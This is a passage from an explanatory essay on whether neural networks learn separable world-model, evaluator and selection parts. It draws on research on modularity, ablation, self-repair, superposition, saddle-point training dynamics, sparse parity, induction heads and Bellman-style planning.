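Any uneven set of weights forms some clusters by chance, so Filan and colleagues compared each network with copies whose weights had been shuffled within each layer. Large image classifiers trained on ImageNet were more clusterable than 99% of their shuffled copies. Networks trained on CIFAR-10, a set of small images, were usually no more clusterable than their shuffled copies. The exceptions had been trained with both dropout, which switches off random neurons during training, and pruning, which deletes weights. An earlier paper on the same method, *Pruned Neural Networks are Surprisingly Modular* (2020),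 describes trained networks as "still rather monolithic in an absolute sense".

Clusters of neurons need not match the planner's roles, either. *Sparse Competition during Training For the Emergence of Specialized Modules* (2026) warns that dividing the architecture into modules doesn't guarantee that the modules learn meaningful functions. A planner's evaluator takes the world model's predictions as input, so the two might be strongly connected even if each had its own neurons.

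Learned masks connect weights to functions more directly. Csordás, van Steenkiste and Schmidhuber (2020), in *Are Neural Nets Modular?*, froze a trained network and trained an on/off switch for every weight. They trained the switches to preserve performance on one chosen task, with a penalty for each weight left on, so the weights that stayed on were the ones the task needed. They then switched off only those weights to see what else depended on them.

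Csordás and colleagues trained networks to compute two sums at once, a + b and c + d, and then removed the weights needed for a + b. A feedforward network's accuracy fell from 100% to 20% on a + b, but only to 94% on c + d. A recurrent network's accuracy after the removal was 2% on a + b and 100% on c + d. The networks had learned addition twice, in largely separate weights, though one adder could have computed both sums. A network that plans could similarly contain several partial world models for different situations, and a researcher looking for a single one might miss them.

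Lepori, Serre and Pavlick (2023), in *Break It Down*, applied masks to the parts of one decision, which is closer to the case of a planner. Their networks saw four images and had to pick the odd one out. In one task, three images showed one shape inside another and touching it, and the fourth broke this rule. If a network judges "inside" and "touching" in separate weights, removing the weights for one should leave the other mostly intact. Many networks showed this pattern. But in a task that combined touching with the number of shapes, a standard image network handled touching in a small removable piece and number more diffusely.

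The same study shows why masks need controls. Lepori and colleagues repeated the procedure on untrained networks with random weights. Three sets of results from trained networks, including those for number, did not differ significantly from the results for the random networks. Training a mask searches a huge number of possible subnetworks, so it can find one that seems specialized even if the original training never produced it.

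### Damaging one function and sparing the other

If an ablation harms a network's evaluations but not its predictions, evaluation might just be more fragile than prediction. Neuroscientists therefore look for a double dissociation, in which damage to one part harms the first function but spares the second, and damage to another part does the reverse.

Recent language models show this pattern on a large scale. Han, Andreas and colleagues (2026), in *Modular Cognitive Architecture Emerges in Large Language Models*, gave six models 46 tasks in four domains: language, formal reasoning, physical reasoning and social reasoning. For each task they identified the 0.1% of neurons that mattered most. These sets overlapped by 12.9% on average for two tasks in the same domain and by 3.0% for tasks in different domains. The researchers then replaced the activations of one task's neurons with values from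 a version of the problem that had a different answer. Accuracy fell by 25.9 percentage points on other tasks in the same domain, but by only 2.5 points on tasks in other domains. The separation was weaker for physical reasoning (16.0 points within the domain against 4.1 outside it) and social reasoning (7.9 against 2.0).

These separations are between subjects, not between the roles in planning. A model could use different neurons for physics and grammar but, within each subject, use the same neurons to predict and to evaluate. Ablations in game-playing networks come closer to testing whether the roles are separable.

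The result of an ablation also depends on what the experimenter counts as a part. Saha, Bergen and Khosla (2026), in *Neural networks are more modular than single neurons suggest*, distinguish three levels of modularity. At the strictest level, each function has its own neurons. At the next, a rotation of the activations separates the functions, as taking sums and differences separates p and v above. The loosest level also allows the directions to be at any angle to one another. They trained recurrent networks on 11 cognitive tasks and looked for a double dissociation between two of them: responding in the direction opposite to a stimulus, and judging which of two stimuli is stronger. They scored the dissociation with an index that is 0 when there is no selective damage.

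| How the experimenter divides the activations | Index, softplus network | Index, tanh network |
|---|---|---|
| By neuron | 0.59 | 0.00 |
| By rotated directions | 0.73 | 0.37 |
| By directions at any angle | 0.70 | 0.47 |

Softplus and tanh are functions that a unit can apply to its summed input. Ablating only neurons would make the tanh network look completely entangled, but dividing the same activations differently shows a clear separation.

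Training conditions also affect how separable a network's parts are. *Sparsity-driven emergence of functional modularity in multitask neural networks* (2026) describes a network that learned five rules under a penalty that pushes unneeded weights towards zero. Silencing its weights one at a time showed that different rules depended on different weights, and the pattern recurred in independently trained networks.

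### Replacing the goal

Swapping the objective is a harder test than ablation because the remaining parts have to work with the new objective, while an ablated planner passes if the damage stays in one place. Suppose an experimenter finds where a chess network represents the value of a queen and lowers it from 9 to 1. If the network is modular, it should immediately start giving up queens for knights, including in positions where the loss comes several moves later, and it should still predict the recaptures correctly. If its play changes only in simple captures, many separate heuristics probably also encode the old value.

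Stockfish passes a version of this test by design because its evaluator can be replaced. In a trained network, the experimenter has to find the objective before replacing it, so a failed swap may mean either that the network has no separate evaluator or that the experimenter changed the wrong directions.

### Why a module can be missed

A search can miss a module because of superposition, the overlapping storage of features in the same neurons. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a textbook account of deep learning theory, explains that a network can represent more features than it has dimensions by giving them directions that are not at right angles. *Toy Models of Superposition* (2022) studies small networks that store five features in two dimensions. If the five directions are evenly spaced, neighbours are 72 degrees apart. When one feature is active at strength 1, a reading along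 either neighbouring direction gives cos 72° ≈ 0.31, and a reading along either of the other two gives about −0.81. The network can remove these false readings by subtracting 0.31 from every reading and setting negative results to zero. This works well if the features are rare, because two are then unlikely to be active together.

Ablation makes the five features look badly entangled, though the network normally has little trouble telling them apart. If an experimenter removes everything along the first feature's direction, the reading for either of its two neighbours, when active, drops from 1 to about 0.90. The reading for either of the other two drops to about 0.35. Rotation cannot prevent this, because two dimensions have room for only two directions at right angles. A world model and an evaluator stored in this way could fail an intervention test and still do distinct jobs in normal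 use.

Different calculations in a network can share neurons, just as stored features can. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (2026), a review, describes networks trained to output the absolute values of many rarely active numbers. Computing each absolute value separately would need two units per number, one for positive values and one for negative. The trained networks instead shared units between numbers, with several units jointly computing one output.

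Self-repair causes the opposite error, since ablating an important part may do little damage. McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023), in *The Hydra Effect*, ablated attention layers in a language model as it completed factual statements. When they ablated middle layers, where the effect was strongest, changes in later layers made up for about 70% of the drop in the score of the model's preferred word. Dropout can't explain this, because the model was trained without it.

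In *Conditional Co-Ablation*, Gong, Lu and colleagues (2026) examine a well-studied task in GPT-2 Small, an early language model. The model has to complete a sentence in which Mary and John go to a store and John gives a drink to someone. Three attention heads help it answer "Mary". The intact model scores the correct name 2.57 higher than the wrong one. Ablating all three heads changes this lead by only 0.28, because eight backup heads compensate. Ablating all eleven does 1.9 times as much damage as the sum of their individual effects. Gong and colleagues also prove that a fully dormant backup can look identical to an irrelevant part if researchers test parts one at a time in an intact network. They found most of the backups by removing the main heads and checking which other heads became more important.

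Researchers disagree about what self-repair is. Rushing and Nanda (2024), in *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, found it in models of several families and sizes, but it was incomplete, varied greatly between prompts, and seemed unlikely to have a single explanation. Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026), in *Every Ablation Is a Dose*, argue that it does have one. Instead of deleting the signal from an important neuron, they varied its strength λ from 1 (normal) through 0 (absent) to −1 (reversed). The contribution of a later component was close to a straight line,

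E(λ) = own + γλ.

Suppose own is 1 and γ is −2. The component contributes −1 in the intact network, where it opposes the model's answer, and +1 once the signal is gone. It follows the same rule in both cases, even though it appears to have switched on to help. Ahmad and colleagues found a reliable slope in 68 of 81 components across four language models, and 52 of these slopes were negative. Their main task was judging statements true or false, while Rushing and Nanda used general text, so the simple rule may not explain everything Rushing and Nanda observed. Under either explanation, a weak ablation effect is poor evidence that a part has no role.

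### Why order needs checkpoints

Ablating a finished network can't reveal the order in which its parts arose, because the result depends only on the final weights. Two training runs could end with identical weights even if prediction was useful by itself during one and useless without evaluation during the other.

To tell the two runs apart, researchers need checkpoints, which are copies of the weights saved at intervals during training. For the chess network with the pawn signal, a probe could show when information about recaptures first appears, but researchers would also have to ablate the signal at each checkpoint to find out whether the network uses it. If ablation made the moves worse at a checkpoint where the network could not yet compare longer exchanges, the prediction was useful before the network could make those comparisons, and premise 2 would be false for that network. The checkpoints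 have to be close together, because two parts that develop one after the other between saves will seem to appear at the same time.

Research on modularity has mostly examined networks after training. Filan and colleagues varied whether a network could memorize random images and report that clusters develop alongside learning, but clusters alone aren't enough to tell which function came first. Lepori and colleagues found that pretraining on general text led to more consistent modules in a language model, so earlier training can affect how separable the parts become. Saha and colleagues list how their subspaces change during training as an unexplored question.

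A stronger test would be to restart training from an early checkpoint with the predictive signal disabled. If the later comparison still developed at the usual point in training, it didn't need that signal to develop. If it failed to develop, or took much longer, the signal probably contributed to its development, though the researcher would have to check that disabling an unrelated part of similar size didn't have the same effect.

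## How gradient descent treats parts that only pay off together

Gradient descent may still be able to build a planner with three separate parts, each useless without the other two, because a part can be weak instead of absent. A small model is enough to work out what training does to weak parts.

Let a, b and c be the strengths of the world model, the evaluator and selection, where 0 means that a part is absent and 1 that it works perfectly. Suppose that success depends on their product, so the loss is

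L = ½(1 − abc)².

If any part is at 0, the loss is ½ however good the other two are. This is premise 2 in its strictest form. Gradient descent pushes each strength against the slope of the loss, and for c the push is

−∂L/∂c = ab(1 − abc).

The term in brackets is the remaining error, and ab is how much abc increases per unit increase in c. The expressions for a and b have the same form, with bc and ac in place of ab. Below, time is the number of training steps multiplied by the step size, so one unit of time is 100 steps of size 0.01.

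### One part missing, two missing, all three weak

If a and b start at 1 and c starts at 0, the push on c is 1 × 1 × (1 − 0) = 1, so c begins to grow at once. If a and b stay at 1, c follows 1 − e^(−t), which passes 0.5 after 0.7 time units and 0.95 after 3. If a and b were only half developed, the initial push would be 0.25, so c would still grow, but more slowly.

When a is 1 and both b and c are 0, the products ab, ac and bc are all zero, so there is no push on any part, and training that started exactly there would stay there. But if b and c start at 0.01, each grows in proportion to the other, so both grow exponentially and reach 0.5 in about 4 time units.

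If all three parts are weak and have the same strength x, the growth rate is

dx/dt = x²(1 − x³).

While x is small, the growth rate is almost exactly x², so growing from x₀ to x takes about 1/x₀ − 1/x time units. The plateau therefore lasts about 1/x₀, or roughly 10 units from a start of 0.1 and 100 from a start of 0.01. In the slower case, the parts need 50 units to double from 0.01 to 0.02. They reach 0.5 after about 98 units, when the loss has fallen only from 0.50 to 0.38. In the next 1.4 units they reach 0.9 and the loss drops to 0.04. The loss curve makes it look as if training failed for a long time and then suddenly succeeded, although the parts were growing the whole time.

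In this model, a single missing part never blocks gradient descent, but two parts at exactly zero do. Starting the parts at small nonzero values delays progress.

The point where all three strengths are zero is a saddle point, meaning that the gradient there is zero but the loss falls in some directions and rises in others. Moving all three parts to 0.1 lowers the loss from 0.500 to 0.499, while moving them to −0.1 raises it to 0.501. Singh, Moskovitz and colleagues (2024), in *What needs to go right for an induction head?*, use a version of the model in which each part is a list of numbers instead of a single number. They prove that zero is a saddle point there too, and explain why extra parts make it harder to escape. A step of size ε in every part lowers the loss by about ε² if there are two parts, but only by about ε³ if there are three. The plateau became shorter when they held one of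 three parts at its final value throughout training, and disappeared when they held two.

Rawal and DeWeese (2026), in *A Theory of Saddle Escape in Deep Nonlinear Networks*, give a formula for any number of weak parts in a chain of single weights. With the other parts at full strength, and 0.5 as the end of the plateau, it gives these times:

| Parts that start weak | Time from 0.1 | Time from 0.01 |
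|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.4 | 0.5 |
| 2 | 1.6 | 3.9 |
| 3 | 8 | 98 |
| 4 | 48 | about 5,000 |

The same pattern provably holds in deep networks with smooth units. If the first r layers start at a small scale ε and the rest at normal scale, the time to leave the saddle doesn't depend on ε for r = 1, grows as log(1/ε) for r = 2, and grows as 1/ε^(r−2) for r of 3 or more. The total number of layers affects only the constant factor. Experiments on two standard image datasets, MNIST and CIFAR-10, agreed closely with these predictions. The theorem is about layers, not roles in planning, but it suggests that the delay depends on how many pieces are still weak rather than how many the finished mechanism contains.

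The number of weak pieces can still be large. *Exponential Convergence Time of Gradient Descent for One-Dimensional Deep Linear Neural Networks* (2018) shows that training time for a product of k single weights can grow exponentially with k from standard starting values. All of these results depend heavily on the starting values. Zhang, Saxe and Latham (2025), in *Saddle-to-Saddle Dynamics Explains A Simplicity Bias Across Neural Network Architectures*, describe networks that pass near one saddle after another and use more of their units after each, but note that the same architectures can learn smoothly from different starting values.

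### A separate reward for one part

Adding ½(1 − a)² to the loss represents a direct reward for prediction. This gives the world model a push of 1 − a that doesn't depend on b or c. Within a few time units a is close to 1, and b and c then grow exponentially, as in the case of two weak parts.

Starting from 0.01, the evaluator and selection now reach 0.5 after about 5 time units instead of 98. Starting from 0.001, they take about 7 instead of almost 1,000. Even an extra reward a tenth as strong still cuts the 98 units to about 10. When two of the parts have separate rewards, the third gets a substantial push almost from the beginning.

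A separate reward for one part can also let training build a planner that it otherwise couldn't. Many training methods include weight decay, which shrinks every weight slightly at each step. If decay removes λx from each part per unit of time, three equal weak parts grow at a rate of about x² − λx, which is negative whenever x is below λ. With λ at 0.02, parts that start at 0.01 shrink toward zero and the planner never develops. This is the irreducibility argument's best case within the model, because training fails to build the parts even though they don't start at zero. But this case requires all three parts to be weak at once. Once the separate reward has brought a close to 1, the other two grow at a rate of about x − λx, and a decay of 0.02 barely slows them.

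Animal trainers rely on a similar effect when they use shaping, which means teaching the parts of a task before the whole. Lee, Sarao Mannelli and Saxe (2024) write in *Why Do Animals Need Shaping?* that this can determine whether an animal learns a task quickly, slowly or not at all.

### Sparse parity, where partial answers earn nothing

The model makes several things too easy. Each part is a single number, and increasing it is always right, whereas a real part consists of many weights and almost all ways of changing them are useless. A random direction in the space of 10,000 weights typically overlaps with any particular direction by about 1/√10,000, or 0.01, so small starting strengths are likely. The model also has no noise and can't represent a circuit in which the same weights do several jobs.

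Sparse parity is a standard hard problem in which finding only some of the parts doesn't improve accuracy. The input is a list of n random values, each +1 or −1, and the correct answer is the product of k of them. The network isn't told which k. With n = 50 and k = 3, there are 19,600 possible sets. A learner that multiplies two of the three correct values is right exactly half the time, the same as guessing, because the third value is equally likely to be +1 or −1. Its accuracy therefore doesn't show that it is close to the solution.

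In *Hidden Progress in Deep Learning*, Barak, Edelman and colleagues (2022) trained many kinds of network on this problem, including transformers and single units with a wave-shaped response. With a suitable step size, every kind learned the task within 100,000 steps in at least a fifth of trials, for n of 10, 20 and 30 and k of 2, 3 and 4. The number of steps grew as n^O(k), meaning n raised to a power proportional to k. This is close to a known limit, since gradient descent with a constant level of noise needs at least n^Ω(k) steps of computation on any architecture.

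Barak and colleagues argue that the networks did not find the answer by chance, even though the training curves were mostly long plateaus with a sudden drop at the end. Random search would sometimes succeed almost immediately, but they saw no such early successes in a million trials. How long a run took depended largely on the starting weights, not the random order of examples.

Gradient descent can find the inputs that matter without testing one set at a time, because each unit in an untrained network responds a little to every input, and the gradient is slightly different for the inputs that matter. For a single unit with equal weights, Barak and colleagues calculate that this difference is of order n^(−(k−1)/2) and that detecting it takes roughly n^(k−1) examples. For n = 50 and k = 3, leaving out constants, the difference is about 1/50 and the number of examples about 2,500. Training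 slowly amplifies the difference long before accuracy improves.

They also analyse a network that is close to the abc model but has to learn which inputs matter. It multiplies k weighted sums, each over its own share of the inputs, and only one input in each share matters. The average push on the weight of that input in one sum is the product of the corresponding weights in all the others, just as the push on c contains ab. For k of 3 or more and many inputs, they prove that in an idealized, noise-free version of training, the network's error stays above 49% for almost all of the time and then quickly falls to zero.

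Rawal and DeWeese's escape times do not cover this problem, because their theorem requires the answer to have some correlation with the individual inputs, and a parity of two or more values has none. The success of small networks may not carry over to every setting. *Sometimes less is more* (2026) reviews the evidence on parity, including a 2026 study in which transformers were so strongly biased toward simple functions that researchers could construct noisy datasets the models failed to learn.

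### Staircases and leaps

Parity becomes much easier if the pieces earn something along the way. Abbe, Boix-Adserà and Misiakiewicz (2022), in *The merged-staircase property*, compare two functions of three unknown inputs among d:

- z₁z₂z₃
- z₁ + z₁z₂ + z₁z₂z₃

A two-layer network trained by gradient descent can learn the sum z₁ + z₁z₂ + z₁z₂z₃ from a number of examples proportional to d, the number of inputs, but under the same conditions it can't learn the product z₁z₂z₃ alone from that few. Methods that only reweight a fixed set of features need at least on the order of d³ examples for either function. In the sum, z₁ affects the answer by itself, so the network learns it first. Once the network responds to z₁, the term z₁z₂ gives it a direct signal about z₂, and the last term then does the same for z₃.

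A function has the merged-staircase property if its terms can be ordered so that each one brings in at most one new input. Abbe and colleagues prove that this property is necessary for learning from about d examples in their setting, and sufficient apart from rare exceptions. Each term need not extend the one before it. The function z₁ + z₂ + z₃ + z₄ + z₁z₂z₃z₄ qualifies because each input has its own term, which makes it useful alone before the product combines all four. This is the closest mathematical counterpart to parts that first spread because they are useful for something else.

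Their later work covers functions with missing steps. Abbe, Boix-Adserà and Misiakiewicz (2023), in *SGD learning on neural networks*, define a function's leap as the largest number of new inputs that any term brings in at once, with the terms in the best possible order. The staircase above has leap 1 and the bare product has leap 3. They conjecture that the number of training steps grows as

d^max(leap − 1, 1),

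apart from logarithmic factors. They prove a version of this for a class of functions with normally distributed inputs, using two-layer networks and a modified training procedure.

The largest leap largely determines the number of training steps, so a single intermediate reward can greatly shorten training. A product of six unknown inputs among 100 has a leap of 6, so the formula gives 100⁵, or ten billion, steps. Adding a term for the product of the first three inputs reduces the leap to 3 and the number of steps to 100², or ten thousand. In one simulation, a network learned a function whose terms involved 1, 5, 9 and 14 inputs. The error fell in four stages with plateaus between them, and the last and largest leap took the longest.

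These theorems are about products of independent random inputs, not plans, but they make the earlier contrast between kinds of training task more exact. A task that rewards each extra step of lookahead is like a staircase. If a task that rewarded only a complete ten-step plan behaved like a product of ten unknown inputs among 100, the formula would give 10^18 gradient descent steps. Gradient descent could still learn the task in principle, but training would take too long to be practical.

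### Induction heads form from parts that need each other

Researchers have watched one such mechanism, the induction head, develop in real networks. It is an attention head that continues a pattern from earlier in the input. Given the sequence "A 0 B 1 A", it finds what followed the earlier A and outputs 0. It depends on a head in an earlier layer, which marks each item with the item before it. Singh and colleagues presume that neither head reduces the loss without the other. In large language models, induction heads appear at about the same time as a sudden drop in the loss.

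Singh and colleagues trained small two-layer transformers on a task that requires this mechanism. Each sequence showed two handwritten characters with labels, then repeated one of the characters, and the network had to give its label. The labels changed at random from sequence to sequence, so memorizing them did not help. The networks first learned to answer with one of the two labels in the sequence, which gives 50% accuracy. Their accuracy stayed there for a long time, then rose abruptly to 99.99%.

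To find the parts behind this jump, the researchers supplied perfect versions of some parts of the computation throughout training and let the network learn the rest. When they supplied the whole first-layer step, the drop in the loss took about 75,000 iterations instead of 200,000. When they supplied everything except copying the label to the output, the network learned copying smoothly, with no plateau. It learned matching almost as smoothly when they supplied the first layer and copying. They concluded that the jump comes mainly from three interacting parts: marking each item with its predecessor, matching, and copying. Earlier work had concentrated on the first two because copying seemed easy.

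This is how the abc model behaves when two parts are present and the third is missing. Singh and colleagues also gave the network an imperfect matching head, which put 70% of its attention on the right label and 30% on the wrong one. The network still learned copying without the usual plateau, though more slowly than with perfect matching, so even a partly working part helped it learn the others. The first layer may also have begun with a different function, since its heads contributed directly to the output before the jump but not by the end of training.

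Induction heads are thus a counterexample to the claim that gradient descent can hardly produce parts that need each other. The example is modest, since the parts are simple and the network is small. A planner might need many more parts, or parts that are much harder to learn.

In the abc model, supplying any one part helps equally, but the parts of a mechanism may differ in how much they help. Gopalani and Hu (2025), in *What Happens During the Loss Plateau?*, trained a one-layer transformer to add neighbouring numbers in a list, with sums that wrap around at 17. During the plateau, it got only the first output right, which is a copy of the first number, but its attention was already shifting towards the correct positions. Starting a new network with the final attention weights and embeddings (the lists of numbers that represent each input) removed the plateau. Starting one with only the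 final embeddings, or only the final weights of the layers after attention, left a substantial plateau. Attention was the bottleneck here, so for a planner it may matter a great deal which part training rewards separately.

### Gradient steps and mutations

Participants in a forum discussion of the evolution analogy disagreed about whether gradient descent can build parts before they are useful. One argued that it can, because each update changes many weights at once, whereas natural selection changes one thing at a time and needs every change to be useful by itself. On this view, training could assemble algorithms with several steps that are useful only when complete, possibly including dangerous mesa-optimizers. Another replied that a single mutation can have many effects over a lifetime, and asked whether gradient descent also needs each weight change to be beneficial, but on a much finer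 scale. A third answered that the effects of mutations are mostly additive and fairly separate.

The abc model mostly supports the reply about gradient descent. Suppose all three parts are at 0.01, so their product is one in a million. Doubling one part adds one millionth to the product, while doubling all three adds seven millionths, more than twice the sum of the separate gains. Changing the parts together is therefore an advantage, but gradient descent calculates each push as if the other parts were fixed, so it doesn't account for the extra gain in advance. It can still strengthen a part whose present benefit is tiny. But if b and c are exactly zero, their slopes are zero, and the ability to change both at once doesn't help.

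Natural selection has trouble with benefits that small, because chance would swamp an advantage of one in a million in all but very large populations. Gradient descent can follow such a small slope if it averages over enough examples, although noise limits it too, as the parity results show. Mutation has the advantage where the slope is exactly zero, because it can still make a jump there. A useless part can spread by chance until a second mutation makes it useful, and the digital organisms of Lenski and colleagues even built on a harmful mutation.

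Exact zeros are uncommon in a network that starts with random weights, but they occur. If a unit replaces negative sums with zero, and its sum is negative for every training example, its output is always zero and no gradient reaches its incoming weights. The unit stays that way unless changes in earlier layers make its sum positive for at least one example.

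## How one circuit can predict, evaluate and select at once

Each role has its own number in the abc model, but a single weight in a real network can serve several roles. A toy agent in a corridor illustrates this.

### A corridor with one adjustable weight

The corridor is a row of squares with a goal at one end. The goal square has activation 1. Each square passes a fraction k of its activation to the next, so a square d steps from the goal has activation k^d. The agent compares the two squares beside it and steps toward the one with the stronger activation if that activation is at least 0.1. Otherwise it stays where it is.

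With k = 0.5, the activations one, two, three and four squares from the goal are 0.5, 0.25, 0.125 and 0.0625. An agent four squares from the goal is next to a square with activation 0.125, so it moves there, and the activation beside it grows with every step. An agent five squares away never moves, because the strongest activation beside it is 0.0625. An agent d squares away finds the goal if k^(d−1) is at least 0.1.

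| k | Activation 1, 2 and 3 squares from the goal | Farthest start that succeeds |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0, 0, 0 | 1 square |
| 0.5 | 0.5, 0.25, 0.125 | 4 squares |
| 0.8 | 0.8, 0.64, 0.512 | 11 squares |
| 0.9 | 0.9, 0.81, 0.729 | 22 squares |

A nonzero k between two squares means that they are adjacent. The activations that k produces rank the squares from worse to better, and the size of k determines how far from the goal the agent can start. The agent never lists or scores a whole route, so it looks ahead without explicit search.

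Because k does all this at once, a change to it has more than one correct description. With k = 0.9, the agent can be described as having an evaluator that values the goal 10% less for each step of delay, or a world model that predicts a 10% chance at each step that the walk ends for good. *An Optimal Tightness Bound for the Simulation Lemma* (Lobel and Parr, 2024) mentions the same two interpretations of the discount factor, the number by which reinforcement learning multiplies a reward for each step of delay.

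The location of the goal is easier to separate. If squares pass activation in both directions and keep only the strongest signal they receive, an experimenter can make the agent walk to a different square by moving the activation of 1 there, without changing k.

### What training would do to k

Whether training can raise k from zero depends on how the agent chooses. With the hard threshold of 0.1, an agent two squares away gains nothing until k reaches 0.1. The next gain, for an agent three squares away, comes at about 0.32, and the one after that at about 0.46. The success rate is constant between these values, so gradient descent has no gradient to follow.

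Noise in the choice removes the flat stretches. Suppose the agent always moves, and steps toward the goal with probability 1/(1 + e^(−10Δ)), where Δ is the difference in activation between its two neighbours. Two squares from the goal, this probability is 0.50 at k = 0, 0.525 at k = 0.01, 0.62 at k = 0.05 and 0.73 at k = 0.1, so even the smallest increase in k helps. Three squares away, k = 0.01 makes almost no difference, but k = 0.3 raises the probability to 0.69. If training includes starts at many distances, training from the near ones raises k first, and the higher k later helps the agent from the far ones.

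A task with only distant starts is harder. If the agent always starts ten squares away with exactly ten moves, a better choice two squares from the goal helps only if the agent gets that far. While k is near zero, the agent's first eight choices are coin flips. The initial push on k is 256 times weaker than for an agent that starts two squares away with two moves.

The example still assumes a goal detector, which sets the goal square to 1, and a step rule, which moves the agent toward the stronger neighbour. Together these are already useful at k = 0, as a reflex that moves the agent onto a goal right beside it. Training can therefore reward both before any lookahead exists. After that, only k is missing, which is the easy case in the abc model. A defender of the irreducibility argument could reply that the reflex has two parts, and that the detector is useless without the rule. That is true,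 but two parts arising together is a much smaller coincidence than a whole planner arising at once.

The example also assumes a map with one unit per square, the same k everywhere, and enough rounds of passing. Activation needs 21 rounds to reach the neighbour of an agent 22 squares away, and in a feedforward network each round would need its own layer. So the corridor shows that a series of small, useful improvements can exist, given a suitable architecture. Networks might or might not follow it, but Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues (2025), in *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels*, found a learned counterpart of k in a puzzle-playing network. When they multiplied it by 1.4, the network could sustain longer paths.

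Neuroscientists have proposed similar circuits for navigation. In *Spatial Learning and Action Planning in a Prefrontal Cortical Network Model*, a signal starts at the goal and travels backwards through learned links between places. When it reaches the simulated animal's position, it triggers a second signal that runs forward along the route. With simple spreading, differences in signal strength shrink with distance from the goal. At k = 0.9, an agent 22 squares away has to distinguish 0.109 from 0.089, and a little noise could prevent that. Khajeh-Alijani, Urbanczik and Senn (2015), in *Scale-Free Navigational Planning by Neuronal Traveling Waves*, avoid this problem by encoding direction in the timing of repeated waves from the goal, which works at any distance.

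### The Bellman equation

The corridor is a special case of a much older method. Bellman (1954), in *The Theory of Dynamic Programming*, considered problems that require a long series of decisions. Comparing every possible series is usually impractical, and he pointed out that it is also unnecessary, because it is enough to know what to do now in each state. His principle of optimality is that, whatever the first decision is, the remaining decisions must be the best ones for the state it leads to. In the form now common in reinforcement learning, the value V of a state s satisfies

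V(s) = max over a of [ r(s, a) + γ Σ p(s′ | s, a) V(s′) ].

Here r(s, a) is the immediate reward for action a, p(s′ | s, a) is the probability that it leads to state s′, the sum runs over all possible next states, and γ is the discount factor. Suppose one action gives a reward of 2 and leads to a state worth 5, while another gives no reward and leads with equal probability to states worth 10 and 8. With γ = 0.9, the first action is worth 2 + 0.9 × 5 = 6.5 and the second is worth 0.9 × 9 = 8.1, so the agent takes the second.

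In the equation, the probabilities p are the world model used for prediction, r and V are used for evaluation, and the maximum is used for selection. V also summarizes every later prediction, evaluation and choice in a single number. The corridor has no rewards before the goal, the goal's value is fixed at 1 and γ is k, so the solution is V = k^d.

Bellman solved such equations by successive approximation, and one version of his procedure is directly relevant to premise 2. It starts with a default policy, however crude, and computes its return. It then finds the best first decision, assuming the default follows, and repeats. After n rounds, the planner makes n well-chosen decisions and then falls back on the default. Bellman showed that the return never falls from one round to the next. Planning depth can therefore grow one step at a time without a useless intermediate stage, as long as the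 world model is correct and the starting values are the true returns of the default. However, the procedure includes maximization from the start, so it cannot explain where selection comes from.

A neural network can do the same calculation. *Value Iteration Networks* (2016) describes a module for problems laid out on a grid. A convolution applies the same small set of weights around every square, combining the rewards and current values into one score per action. The largest score at each square becomes its new value, and the network repeats both steps K times. Training adjusts the weights by gradient descent. A weight of 0.45 on a neighbouring square could represent a 50% chance of moving there with a discount of 0.9, or a 45% chance with no discount. However, the rewards are a separate input, and the programmers supplied the repetition and the maximum.

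### Predictions stored ready for evaluation

An agent can also do its predicting in advance. Dayan (1993), in *Improving Generalization for Temporal Difference Learning*, introduced the successor representation, in which states with similar futures get similar descriptions. For each pair of states, it stores the discounted number of visits M(s, s′) that an agent starting in s should expect to make to s′. If T holds the probabilities of moving from each state to each other state under the agent's current policy, then

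M = I + γT + γ²T² + … = (I − γT)^(−1),

where I accounts for the starting state itself. The value of a state is a weighted sum of the rewards R:

V(s) = Σ M(s, s′) R(s′).

If an agent always walks through squares A, B and C to an exit G, and γ = 0.9, then A's entries for A, B, C and G are 1, 0.9, 0.81 and 0.729. If the only reward is 1 at G, A is worth 0.729. If C then gets a reward of 1 and G a penalty of 1, A is worth 0.81 − 0.729 = 0.081. The agent finds this new value by multiplying and adding, without simulating the walk. *Reinforcement Learning* (2024), an overview of the field, stresses that the agent needs neither to simulate futures at decision time nor to learn a new value function when the reward changes.

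The representation handles other changes less well. If someone locks the door between B and C, the entries for A still include visits to C and G. *Learning Successor Features with Distributed Hebbian Temporal Memory* (2023) notes that the representation can't immediately adjust to a change in how states lead to one another. The stored numbers also depend on the old policy. If a reward appears one step behind A, A's value doesn't rise, because this agent never walks that way and the entry for that state is 0. So the rewards are separable from the rest under intervention, but the same numbers encode both facts about the world and the agent's own choices.

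This puts the successor representation between the two usual categories of reinforcement learning, model-based and model-free. AIhub's *The successor representation gamma models and infinite horizon prediction* (2021) argues that the line between them is less clear than the names suggest. *Predictive representations can link model-based reinforcement learning to model-free mechanisms* (Russek, Momennejad and colleagues, 2017) uses the representation to explain how brains might build planning on top of simpler learning from reward. Machinery for one job would then later support another.

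A simple recurrent network can compute the successor representation. *Neural learning rules for generating flexible predictions and computing the successor representation* (Fang, Aronov and colleagues, 2023) describes a network that stores the transition probabilities in the connections between neurons and takes the current state as input. Each pass through these connections extends the prediction by one step, and the activity settles at exactly that state's row of the successor representation matrix M. The connections are learned by counting which states follow which, so learning needs no reward. In simulated random walks around a circular track, the network learned the representation correctly.

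A separate gain multiplies all the connections and acts as γ. Raising it makes the network predict further ahead without new learning, though earlier work found that such networks become unstable if the gain is too high. Fang and colleagues' design thus splits the corridor's k into two parts, one for which states are adjacent and one for how far ahead to predict. The same calculation can therefore be more or less entangled, depending on how a network stores it.

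### World models that are right only where it counts

A world model can also be a separate part and still depend on the evaluator. Grimm, Barreto and colleagues (2020), in *The Value Equivalence Principle for Model-Based Reinforcement Learning*, compare models by what they do inside a Bellman calculation. For a policy π and a function v that assigns values to states, define

T_π[v](s) = expected value of r(s, a) + γ v(s′),

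with actions a chosen by π and next states s′ predicted by the model. Two models are value equivalent for a set of policies and a set of value functions if they give the same answer for every combination of the two.

Suppose an action leads to state X with probability 0.8 and to state Y with probability 0.2, and v gives X a value of 10 and Y a value of 0. The expected value is 8. A false model predicts that the action always leads to a third state, Z. If v gives Z a value of 8, planning with this model still produces the correct expected value. But if the agent's goal changes so that X is worth 0 and Y is worth 10, while Z stays at 8, the correct expected value becomes 2 and the false model still gives 8.

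Grimm and colleagues prove that each added policy or value function can only shrink the set of equivalent models, until at most the true model remains. They also bound how fast the set shrinks. In a world with 10 states and 4 actions, there are 360 free transition probabilities. If the policies cover all four actions, five independent value functions leave at most 200 of these free, and ten leave none. An agent trained for a single goal can therefore have a mostly wrong world model, while training on many different goals forces the model to become more accurate.

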